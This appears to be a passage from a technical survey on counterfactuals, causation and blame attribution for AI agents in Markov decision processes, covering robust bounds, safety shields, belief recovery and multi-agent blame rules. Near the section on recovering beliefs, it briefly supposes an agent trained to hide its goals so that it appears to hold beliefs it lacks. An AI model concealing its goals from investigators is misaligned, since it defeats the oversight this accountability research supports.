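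The new policy did worse than the original one in the simulator, although two standard ways of evaluating a policy from old records had rated it higher. The Gumbel-max counterfactuals overestimated it just as much on average, but they also identified individual patients to examine more closely. In 10 per cent of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these records, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because its state did not include glucose level.

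The experiment is good evidence that counterfactuals can help an expert find the flaws in a model. It did not test whether Gumbel-max gives the right answer for an individual, and a court that relied on the prediction for that patient would have been badly misled. Oberst and Sontag state that no data on states and actions can distinguish their mechanism from others with the same transition probabilities.

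### Bounds across all causal models

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the luck in each step as a complete list of where every action in every state would lead. Instead of picking one mechanism, they consider every way of assigning probabilities to such lists that fits the MDP. The cart's four states and two actions already allow 4⁸ = 65,536 lists, so searching through the possibilities directly is infeasible for larger models. But they prove that the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities depend only on two rows of the transition table, one for the action taken and one for the alternative. With no further assumptions, their formulas give the cart's range of 0.5 to 0.75.

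Such ranges can be very wide, and the uncertainty builds up over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. The second requires that an outcome that occurred be no less likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not be no more likely.

The monotonicity assumption is introduced because the Gumbel-max model can violate it. In one example, a state leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the system moves to state 1. Another state leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Had the system started there, Gumbel-max would put the chance of state 2 at 0.65, so failing to reach state 2 in reality makes it more likely in the counterfactual. Without any assumptions the chance could be anything from 0 to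 1, and with both assumptions it is exactly 0.6.

For the cart, the two assumptions narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.6. The range still extends above 0.5 because the method applies stability only to the outcome that occurred. Given a collision, stability allows that braking could have led to Clear. Narrowing the range to exactly 0.5 requires stability to hold also for runs in which the cart went without colliding.

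Monotonicity is easier to accept as a default than as a rule that always holds. It is false on the second of the two roads, where braking leads to collisions with quick walkers. A collision after going shows that the walker was slow, so a collision after braking would have been less likely than usual. A victim who could prove that the road was like this would have good reason to reject a limit of 0.6. Lally and colleagues say that an expert can drop either assumption where it does not apply, and they provide formulas for those cases.

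The tests used two versions of a grid world, a frozen lake, a sepsis simulation and an aircraft-control problem. The table gives the average width of the bounds, excluding transitions that the bounds rule out. It also gives the lowest expected reward that each of two policies could receive under any compatible causal model, averaged over 100 recorded runs. The robust policy maximises this worst case, while the other is the best policy under Gumbel-max.

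| Environment | Width with both assumptions | Width with neither | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, reliable moves | 0.08 | 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, unreliable moves | 0.55 | 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy was bound to score at least as well as the others in this comparison, because it maximises the quantity in the table. The size of the gaps is more informative, because it shows that a policy that looks best under Gumbel-max can do very badly if another compatible model is the true one, especially in the sepsis problem. The widths of the bounds show that the choice of causal model matters most where outcomes are most random. The assumptions did little to narrow the bounds in any of the five cases.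 Using the formulas was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

Another of their tests is weaker than it looks, because it can expose an error in the calculation but cannot show which causal model is right about a particular run. They averaged the counterfactual results of a new policy over many recorded runs and compared the average with the policy's true expected reward. Their bounds contained the true value, and Gumbel-max came close to it. But every column of the cart's table would pass such a test. In the first column, braking would have avoided half of the collisions and kept all of the clear runs clear, so the share of clear runs would have been 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. In the last, it would have avoided three-quarters of the collisions and spoiled all of the clear runs, and the share would still have been 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

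### When the probabilities come from data

So far, we have treated the transition probabilities as known exactly. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (October 2026), the same researchers, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, extend the bounds to probabilities estimated from recorded runs, each known only to lie within a range. They look for the highest and lowest counterfactual probabilities over every MDP within those ranges and every causal model that fits it. If tests had shown only that braking in Near leads to Hit with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, the cart's range would widen from 0.5–0.6 to 0.25–0.8, even with both assumptions in place.

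More data reduces only part of this uncertainty. In the grid world with reliable moves, the new policy's true expected reward was 333. With an MDP learned from 10,000 simulated runs, the average bounds were 183 and 398. With a million runs they were 241 and 389, and with the exact probabilities they were 249 and 387. The remaining gap of 138 points comes entirely from not knowing the causal model.

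In the October paper, Lally and colleagues also ask how few of the agent's actions would have had to change to guarantee a better result. They relate this to actual causation, a philosophical and mathematical account of what caused a particular event. Roughly, a set of actions is an actual cause of an outcome if changing only those actions would have changed the outcome, and no smaller part of the set has this property. Applying this definition requires knowing the luck exactly. Lally and colleagues instead require that the expected result reach a chosen threshold under every compatible model.

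For a cart that went in both states, braking only in Far guarantees a 0.9 chance of avoiding the collision, while braking only in Near guarantees just 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 requires both changes. The changes needed therefore depend on how much improvement someone asks for. The same was true of one of the paper's grid-world runs, which ended in a fire. Changing one action kept most of the counterfactual runs out of the fire, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60 per cent reached it.

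Using Gumbel-max often led to the conclusion that fewer changes would have been enough. This is a serious error in an accident inquiry because it makes a disaster look easier to avoid than the evidence supports.

### Causes that raise the probability

All of this assumes that "the same luck" means something when the action is different. If the tyres would have gripped or slipped by pure chance, there may be no fact about how braking would have turned out. Someone with this doubt can define causes using only the probabilities in the MDP.

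*On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) defines a cause by two principles. It comes before its effect, and it raises the effect's probability. An extended version, *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022), describes this as a weaker form of counterfactual reasoning, in which the effect would have been less likely without the cause but might still have happened.

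Let E be a set of final states, the effect, and C a set of other states. C is a global cause of E if every policy π with some chance of reaching C satisfies

Pr_π(reach E | reach C) > Pr_π(reach E).

C is a strict cause if the inequality also holds for each state in C separately, given that the system enters C at that state. Every strict cause is a global cause, but not every global cause is strict. In one of the paper's examples, a system moves to state c₁ or state c₂ with probability 1/3 each. The effect always follows c₁ and follows c₂ a quarter of the time. The probability that it occurs without either state is 1/12, so its overall probability is 1/2. After c₁ or c₂ it is 5/8, which makes the pair a global cause. The pair is not a strict cause, because the probability after c₂ is 1/4, which is below 1/2.

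Several sets may qualify as causes of the same effect, so Baier and colleagues borrow measures of quality from statistics. Recall is the share of effects that the cause precedes. Precision is the share of causes that the effect follows, and the f-score is the harmonic mean of the two. The coverage ratio is the probability that the effect occurs with the cause, divided by the probability that it occurs without the cause.

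| Cause | Recall | Precision | f-score | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| c₁ and c₂ | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5 |

The pair is better for a monitor that must miss as few failures as possible, while c₁ alone gives no false alarms.

A computer can check a strict cause in polynomial time by comparing the lowest chance of the effect after the cause with the highest chance from the start. It can also find out in polynomial time whether any cause exists, because if one does, some single state is a cause by itself. Global causes are harder to check. The first paper showed that polynomial memory is enough, and the extended version placed the problem in coNP, meaning every false claim has a short disproof that a computer can verify quickly. Measuring the quality of a given cause takes polynomial time, as does finding the strict cause with the best recall. Finding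 the best global cause is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists for all cases.

These checks cannot rely on the simple policies that were enough for p_max and p_min. In another example from the paper, one action leads straight to the effect, while the other leads half the time to a state c, from which the effect follows half the time. An agent that always takes the second action has a 1/4 chance of the effect, and reaching c raises it to 1/2. But if the agent chooses by tossing a coin, the chance is 5/8 at the start and only 1/2 after c. So c is not a cause, but we can see this only by considering policies that use randomness.

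The inequality must hold for every policy, which is a strict requirement. In the cart's model, it rules out Near, the obvious cause of Hit. Under brake-go, reaching Near raises the chance of a collision from 0.08 to 0.8. Under go-go, the cart always reaches Near, so reaching it leaves the chance at 0.8 and the inequality doesn't hold. No other state satisfies the requirement either, so the collision has no cause. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no cause for this reason, and suggest restricting the policies, such as to those that fit the agent's logs. If the cart is known to brake in Far, Near becomes a cause.

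The definition can also apply to actions. To test going in Near, we make two copies of the model from that state on, one in which the cart must go and one in which it must not, and start in each with probability 1/2. The overall probability of a collision is then 0.6, and it is 0.8 in the copy where the cart goes, so going raises the probability. Going in Far passes the same test, even if the cart then brakes in Near in the first copy and goes in Near in the second. The construction works only for states that the agent cannot revisit.

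### A thousand visits to Near

Suppose carts of this type go in the Near state 1,000 times and hit about 800 people. If they had all braked, they would have hit about 400. Every causal model compatible with the MDP gives this same difference, which is the figure a regulator or fleet insurer needs. We can use probability-raising causes and the scope of agency to answer questions of this kind, about what an action tends to do.

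If the cart had braked, as few as 400 of the 800 victims might have escaped, or as many as 600 if braking would have hit 200 other people instead. On the icy road, the chance of a collision is 0.8 whatever the cart does, so the scope of agency is 0 and going does not raise the probability of Hit. Yet up to 200 of the 800 victims there might have escaped if the cart had braked, with 200 others hit in their place. Counterfactual stability rules this out by assuming that a change of action cannot alter the outcome when the probabilities stay the same. Without that assumption, a manufacturer can show that braking would not have reduced the number of collisions, but it cannot rule out that braking would have saved a particular victim.

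A victim's lawyer can still use the transition probabilities alone to calculate the minimum chance that the alternative would have prevented the harm. Whatever the causal model, this minimum is the fall in risk divided by the original risk. For the cart in Near, it is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. To show that the chance was higher, the lawyer would need evidence that the MDP leaves out, about the road, the brakes or the person crossing.

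## What the agent could know

A court may hear evidence about the road and the person crossing that the cart could not detect. The calculations so far have compared the cart with policies that can respond to anything in the state, even if the cart's sensors could not pick it up. On a rival view, we should judge an agent by what it could have achieved with the information it had.

Suppose a pedestrian steps left or right, each with probability 0.5, when the cart is too close to brake. The cart then swerves left or right, and it hits the pedestrian if it picks the same side. The state before the step is Start, and the two states after it are Left and Right. A cart that sees the step can always swerve away from the pedestrian or always towards them. Therefore, from Start, its lowest and highest chances of a hit are 0 and 1, and its scope of agency is 1.

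A cart that cannot see the pedestrian has to behave the same way in Left and in Right. If it swerves left with probability q, its chance of a hit is

0.5 · q + 0.5 · (1 − q) = 0.5,

whatever the value of q. Every policy open to this cart gives the same result, so its scope is 0.

Missing information does not always reduce what an agent can achieve. If the original cart cannot tell Far from Near, it can still brake every time or go every time, so its chance of a collision still ranges from 0.04 to 0.8. In the swerve example, the missing information matters because the right action depends on it.

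The same problem arises in the crosswalk accident, where a parked truck blocked the car's view. The model's states include facts the car could not know, such as the position of a pedestrian behind the truck. The comparison set excludes policies that stop for no reason but includes ones that brake for a nearby pedestrian the car cannot see. The car's measured scope may therefore overstate its power.

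### Beliefs in place of states

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, describes an agent that does not see the state. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the standard definition, which adds a set of observations to the MDP and a probability O(o | s′, a) that the agent receives observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent can use its observations to work out a belief state, which is a probability for each state it might be in. If b is the old belief, the new one is

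b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / K,

where K is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the swerving cart has a camera that reports the correct side 80 per cent of the time. A reading of "left" raises the cart's belief that the pedestrian is on the left from 0.5 to 0.8. The best policy swerves away from the reported side and hits the pedestrian with probability 0.2. The worst policy swerves towards that side and hits the pedestrian with probability 0.8. The scope is the difference, 0.6. For a camera that is right with probability c, where c is at least 0.5, the scope is 2c − 1, which is 0 if the camera is right half the time and 1 if it is always right.

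Memory can widen the range of what the agent could have achieved when it doesn't see the whole state, though not when it does. If the cart gets three independent readings before it has to swerve, it can remember them and follow the majority, which is wrong with probability 0.104. A cart that reacts only to the latest reading still hits the pedestrian with probability 0.2.

An analyst can turn a POMDP back into an ordinary MDP by treating each belief as a state. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and even short tasks have a huge number of policies. With two actions and two possible readings at each step, a cart that acts once has 4 policies that don't use randomness. A cart that acts three times has 16,384, and one that acts five times has more than four billion billion. (Decentralised POMDPs, in which several agents each see only part of the state, are harder still.)

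In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that if the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the target with more than a given probability. This is true even for an agent that sees nothing, whose policy is a list of actions. A computer can try longer and longer lists, and it will eventually find a good enough one if one exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and there is no general way to determine that it should stop. An accident inquiry can avoid this by considering only a fixed number of steps, which makes the problem finite but often still very large.

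### A robot that sees late

Delay is a common form of missing information. A car that detects a pedestrian half a second late must plan for everywhere the pedestrian could have moved since. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba measures the effect in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it at random. The robot sees the child's position up to three steps late but remembers its own moves. A safety filter called a pre-shield limits the robot to actions that leave it able to avoid the child, however the child moves. The figures below are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

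| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions by the filter | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

The score falls because the filter keeps the robot further from the child's last known position as the delay grows. The first step of delay accounts for 14.1 of the 19.9 treasures lost, so in this game cutting the delay from one step to zero would help much more than cutting it from three steps to two. Two other filters let the robot choose first and then replaced unsafe actions. They intervened less often, but the robot collected fewer treasures with them.

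The filter guarantees safety at every delay in the table, so the robot's ignorance reduces the treasures it collects but causes no collisions. This is possible partly because the robot moves up to three squares at a time while the child moves one. The swerving cart has no such margin, and even a margin is not always enough. Cano Córdoba proves that for any delay, there are games in which danger is arbitrarily many steps away and the agent still cannot be sure of avoiding it. In the simplest of these games, the environment secretly takes one of two branches, and the action that is safe on one is unsafe on the other, as with the swerving cart.

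Delay also makes the calculation slower, because a game with delay is equivalent to an ordinary game with exponentially many states. In a driving simulator, computing a filter for two cars at a junction took 1.5 seconds with no delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps. The filters prevented collisions in all the scenarios tested and intervened earlier when the delay was longer.

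### Blame that starts from beliefs

Some definitions of blame use the agent's information from the start. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by its epistemic state, which consists of probabilities for the different ways the world might work and a utility for each result. To compare the action taken, a, with an alternative, a′, they calculate how much more likely the outcome was under a:

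d = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′)).

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame = d · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

Here c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The degree of blame is the highest value over all the alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The difference in probability is 1, but the cost brings Bob's blame close to 0. For a cart that goes in Near, d is 0.4. If braking costs 1 unit and going costs nothing, the blame is 0.2 with N = 2 and 0.36 with N = 10. Choosing N therefore requires a judgement about how much cost should reduce blame.

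These definitions can disagree sharply with the intention quotient, which compares the agent's policy with the most and least dangerous policies. In every row of the next table, the pedestrian steps left, and the cart swerves left and hits them. The penalty for swerving is the same in either direction. The quotient covers the states Start and Left, and the comparison policies have access to the full state.

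| Cart | Intention quotient | Blame, from the cart's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect camera, steers at the pedestrian | 1 | 1 |
| No camera, always swerves left | 0.75 | 0 |
| Camera right 80 per cent of the time, steers away from the reported side | 0.2 | 0 |
| Camera that swaps left and right, steers away from the reported side | 1 | 0 |

The cart without a camera has a 0.5 chance of hitting the pedestrian at Start and a chance of 1 at Left, so its quotient is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Its scope is 1 in both states. Under the thresholds in the crosswalk study, these values count as evidence that the cart meant to hit the pedestrian, even though it could not see the pedestrian and was following a fixed policy.

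Allowing only blind policies in the comparison set, the obvious remedy, makes the result worse. The scope at Start correctly drops to 0, but the scope at Left is still 1, because the policy "always swerve left" is certain to hit and "always swerve right" is certain to miss. The average scope is now 0.5, the quotient over the trace rises to 1, and the verdict is still "intentional". When a calculation starts from Left, a lucky blind policy looks like a skilful one. The investigator has to start each calculation from the cart's belief instead of the true state. That belief is still 0.5 for each side after the pedestrian has moved, so the scope is 0 throughout and there is no verdict.

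The cart with the swapped camera shows why the agent's own beliefs may be the wrong ones to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the examples of a drunk driver who thinks an accident is unlikely and a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. In such cases, they would use the probabilities the person should have had. If a simple test would have revealed that the camera swapped left and right, the cart should have believed that the pedestrian was on the left, and its degree of blame rises from 0 to 1. Most people would blame whoever skipped the test.

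Intention depends on beliefs too. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that Louis did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was, and Ward and colleagues conclude the same. An MDP that recorded the pedestrian's identity would include a fact that had no effect on what Louis did.

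Ward and colleagues also object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition allows an agent to intend an outcome it does not believe it can influence. Ward and colleagues' own definition rules this out. Suppose someone builds a blind cart to hit people, and it swerves left. Swerving right would have served its purpose equally well, so under this second definition it did not intend the collision by swerving left. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that "hopes" is a better word than "intends" for someone who buys a lottery ticket, and that word seems to fit the cart too.

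### The case for full information

If we judge machines only by the information they had, manufacturers have a reason to build machines that collect less of it. Removing the swerving cart's camera cuts its scope from 1 to 0, and its maker could then argue that no program would have done better. Calculating the scope with full information prevents this, because every cart on the same road then has the same range, however many sensors it has. The investigator also does not have to find out what a machine believed.

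Comparing the two standards also shows how much risk a missing sensor adds. Suppose that carts normally have the camera that is right 80 per cent of the time, but one manufacturer leaves it out. The blind cart has a 0.5 chance of a hit. With the usual camera and a good program, the chance would be 0.2, so the designer's decision to omit the camera accounts for 0.3 of the risk. The remaining 0.2 comes from the limits of ordinary cameras, and none comes from the program. A second cart that has the camera but whose program ignores the readings also has a 0.5 chance of a hit, but in that case the program accounts for the 0.3.

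What counts as full information depends, though, on what the modeller puts in the state. Suppose the cart must choose a side before the pedestrian moves. Even if the cart sees the present perfectly, every policy gives a 0.5 chance of a hit. If the modeller adds a variable for which way the pedestrian is about to step, the scope rises to 1, although no sensor could detect that variable. A good policy then exists that no agent could have found, as with the cart that could have sent an unknown six-digit code.

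It therefore makes sense to judge a program by what it could have achieved with the sensors it had, and a design by what the agent could have achieved with sensors that were reasonable to fit. Applying the second standard is close to asking what the agent should have believed. The full-information range is a useful outer limit because if a cart that saw everything could not have avoided the collision, a better sensor would not have helped.

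### Recovering beliefs from choices

We can judge an agent by its beliefs only if we can find out what they are. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a capable agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent accepts different goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals, and that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

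Their method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose a version of the cart could accept such goals, and engineers used a dummy as the pedestrian and returned the cart to Near after every run. For the next 100 times it brakes there, they offer it the choice of hitting the dummy at most k times or more than k times. Since braking leads to Hit with probability 0.4, an ideal agent would choose "more than k" for k up to 39 and "at most k" from 40 onwards. The value of k at which it switches shows that the probability is about 0.4, even if no such number appears in its program.

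If p is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.4, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.07. For an event with a probability of only 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Even a very capable agent can therefore reveal little about rare accidents, which are often the ones that matter to an inquiry. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals about its next step.

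They tested a simpler version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formula gave no useful guarantee. The average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals. The method may therefore work for agents that fall well short of the theorem's conditions, though 20 states are very few compared with the 120,000 in the crosswalk model.

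These results concern the true transition probabilities, but an inquiry into blame depends on the agent's own estimates of them. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover those estimates if we assume instead that the agent performs nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world. If the recovered model gave braking in Near a 0.99 chance of success, the cart's late braking would look like a mistake about its brakes rather than an attempt to hit someone. But the choices alone do not show which assumption is right. A cart that plans badly, or one trained to hide its goals, could appear to have beliefs it does not have.

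The theorem also applies only when the agent sees the whole state, and Richens and colleagues say it does not establish what an agent knows in any deeper sense. It cannot show where the swerving cart's program located the pedestrian. An investigator could use the belief formula to calculate what the cart should have believed, given its sensors. This would also require the log of camera readings and the probability of each reading in each state, which engineers could measure by testing the camera. Only an examination of the program could show whether it ever calculated a similar belief.

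## Outcomes that depend on several agents

An ordinary MDP treats the other drivers on the road as part of the cart's environment, so its transition probabilities account for their behavior as well as the ice. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend this approach for studying a single agent. They argue that it makes no difference to that agent whether the other drivers follow a sophisticated policy or behave like random events, provided that the transition probabilities are accurate. They leave open how to treat intentions that several agents share, how to divide moral responsibility within a large group, and what to do when a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

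### Two carts that both go

Suppose carts A and B approach a crossing from opposite sides, and the person between them escapes unhurt only if both carts brake. Both go, and the person is hurt. An investigator studying A knows that B is programmed to always go, and builds this into the transition probabilities. The probability of harm is then 1 whatever A does, so A's scope of agency is 0. An investigator studying B in the same way also gets 0. Both investigators used accurate probabilities. Yet the probability of harm was 1 if both carts went and 0 if both braked, so together the carts had a scope of 1.

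More generally, if B brakes with probability b, A's scope is b, so the more reckless one cart is, the less scope the other has. As a result, if two carts were both built to run people over, neither would be judged to behave intentionally unless the varied scenarios included a more careful second cart.

The Shapley value gives each cart a share equal to its average contribution over the two orders in which the carts can switch from going to braking. The first switch changes nothing, and the second lowers the chance of harm from 1 to 0. Each cart is first in one order and second in the other, so its share is (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2.

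### Models with more than one chooser

A multi-agent MDP has the same kind of states as an ordinary one, but its transitions depend on a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_n), which contains one action for each agent. P(s, a, s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′ when the agents take those actions together. For the two carts, the table needs four rows, one for each combination of braking and going. If the agents choose independently, the chance of a joint action is the product of the chances each agent's policy gives to its own action.

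The agents in a multi-agent MDP share one reward, while each agent in a stochastic game, the model that Heitzig and Potham use to measure human power, can have its own. Both models leave every agent's choices open, and the analyst decides which to hold fixed. Fixing every policy gives a Markov chain. Fixing every policy except A's gives the ordinary MDP in which A had no scope. If the analyst fixes none, the best joint policy shows what the carts could have achieved together. Fixing the policies of any group leaves an MDP for the remaining agents, as long as they act as a team, so a model checker can find their lowest chance of harm in the usual way. But the number of groups doubles with each extra agent, so twenty agents form more than a million groups.

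### Five rules for dividing blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare rules for dividing blame in a multi-agent MDP. They start from the loss Δ, which is the best expected reward the agents could have achieved together minus the expected reward of their actual policies. For a group S, Δ_S is the improvement S could have made if everyone else had kept their actual policies. If the reward is 1 when the person is unhurt and 0 otherwise, the two carts have Δ_A = Δ_B = 0 and Δ = 1.

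The five rules are:

- marginal contribution, which blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone;
- max-efficient rationality, which assigns as much blame as it can without giving any group S more than Δ_S;
- the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds to Δ_S over every order in which the agents could join;
- the Banzhaf index, which averages the same additions but gives equal weight to every group of other agents;
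- average participation, a new rule, which splits each Δ_S equally among those members of S who can make a difference to some group, and then averages over all the groups.

The paper tests them against these properties:

| Property | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds Δ | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
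| Efficiency: total blame equals Δ | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |
| Rationality: no group gets more than Δ_S | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Symmetry: equal contributions get equal blame | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance: agents who never make a difference get none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on what an agent adds to each group, and rises with it | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
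| Performance monotonicity: a policy that does better alongside the others' actual policies never brings more blame | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

The property in the last row matters if blame is meant to improve behaviour, and the Shapley value doesn't satisfy it. For example, cart B could have a third action, swerving, which saves the person with probability 0.2 whatever A does. A always goes. If B brakes, the person is certain to be hurt, and B's Shapley blame is 0.1. If B swerves, the person has a 0.2 chance of escaping, yet B's blame rises to 0.4. This happens because half the weight in B's Shapley value is on how well its policy would have worked if A had done its best. In that case braking would have saved the person for certain, while swerving would still have saved them with probability only 0.2. When B swerves instead of braking, its blame falls from 0.2 to 0 under marginal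 contribution and from 0.23 to 0.13 under average participation.

The Shapley value has some merit here, because a cart that brakes is doing its part in the only plan that was sure to work. But someone training B for a road where A always goes would want B to swerve. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together.

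Their first experiment shows the same failure in a grid world. One agent steers, sometimes badly, and a second agent can override it, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans with a model of the first, and the experimenters vary the model's accuracy. The second agent performs best when the model is exactly right, so its blame should be lowest then. This was true under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

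In another experiment, four agents gain a point at each step if at least m of them choose the lower of two levels, and lose a point otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. By the definitions of the rules, the totals are the following multiples of the actual loss:

| Agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
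| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The Banzhaf index can assign too much blame because its shares need not add up to 1. When two of the four agents must change to prevent the loss, each agent's change is decisive for three of the eight possible groups of the other three, so its share is 3/8 and the four shares total 1.5. The Shapley value weights the groups so that the shares always total 1. Marginal contribution assigns too much blame when any one agent could have prevented the loss, because each is assigned all of it, and too little when prevention needed two, because none is assigned any.

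The investigator may also have only estimates of the agents' policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose Blackstone consistency, which requires that an agent never get more blame just because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave. The name comes from William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying the Shapley value to the best estimate typically over-blamed some agent. Giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the data prevented this, but the total blame shrank as the uncertainty grew. Among the rules modified this way, average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge, while marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, even when the errors were fairly small.

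### Which actions caused the outcome

These rules are based on the expected results of policies, but an inquiry usually concerns one event. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) examine which actions caused a particular outcome when each agent sees only part of the state. They add a structural causal model to the decision process and use Gumbel-max as its mechanism in their experiments.

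Lawyers often use the but-for test to find a minimal set of actions without which the outcome would not have happened. For the two carts, neither decision to go passes the test alone, but the two together do.

The but-for test gives odd answers when actions depend on earlier ones. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning there would have been a second, so the but-for cause consists of the first poisoning together with the later inaction. A definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solves this by allowing some actions to be held as they actually were. Holding the second action at "do nothing" makes the first poisoning the cause by itself.

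Another example shows a problem with that definition. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine, and chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison stays in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died.

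Under the 2022 definition, the analyst starts with a minimal but-for set and checks what each agent knew when it acted. An action is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run. Any other action in the set is a contingency, a change that the analyst has to assume but does not count as a cause. In the first story, the assassin's first poisoning is then the cause, and the later inaction is a contingency. In the second story, the bodyguard's choice is no longer a cause.

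Under this definition, a log of the carts' actions is not enough to identify the cause. If B always goes, A's and B's decisions to go are two parts of one cause. If B instead waits a moment and copies A, the log looks the same, but A's decision is the whole cause because B would have braked if A had.

Hana Chockler and Halpern used causes to define degrees of responsibility. If a cause and its contingency together contain k actions, and m of the actions in the cause belong to an agent, the cause gives that agent a degree of m/k. The agent's responsibility is the largest such degree over all causes. An assassin who would have tried only once gets a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again gets 1/2, so the more determined killer bears less responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of k. They also average over all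 causes, with weights the user chooses, because taking part in many causes is a sign of power over the outcome.

They tested the definitions on the card game Goofspiel. In one version with 12 actions per game, most games had at least 13 causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition, and four or more of those causes were not minimal once the contingency was included. Most games also had at least two actions that counted as causes even though the agent would have had different information. Correcting both problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method. Oddities like the bodyguard's are therefore common in ordinary play, at least in this game.

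### Active, passive and contributive responsibility

Other work divides responsibility into kinds before measuring it. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) adds three kinds to a logic for describing what groups of agents can bring about, and with what probability. The definitions come from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), which applied them to plans that don't involve chance.

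- An agent is actively responsible if its actions guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, although some joint plan would have avoided it.
- It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did.
- It is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions were enough for the outcome, and would not have been enough without its own.

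Both carts are actively responsible, because each ensured by going that the person would be hurt, but neither is passively responsible. Mu, Najib and Oren note in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that several agents can be actively responsible for the same outcome, so active responsibility does not divide into shares.

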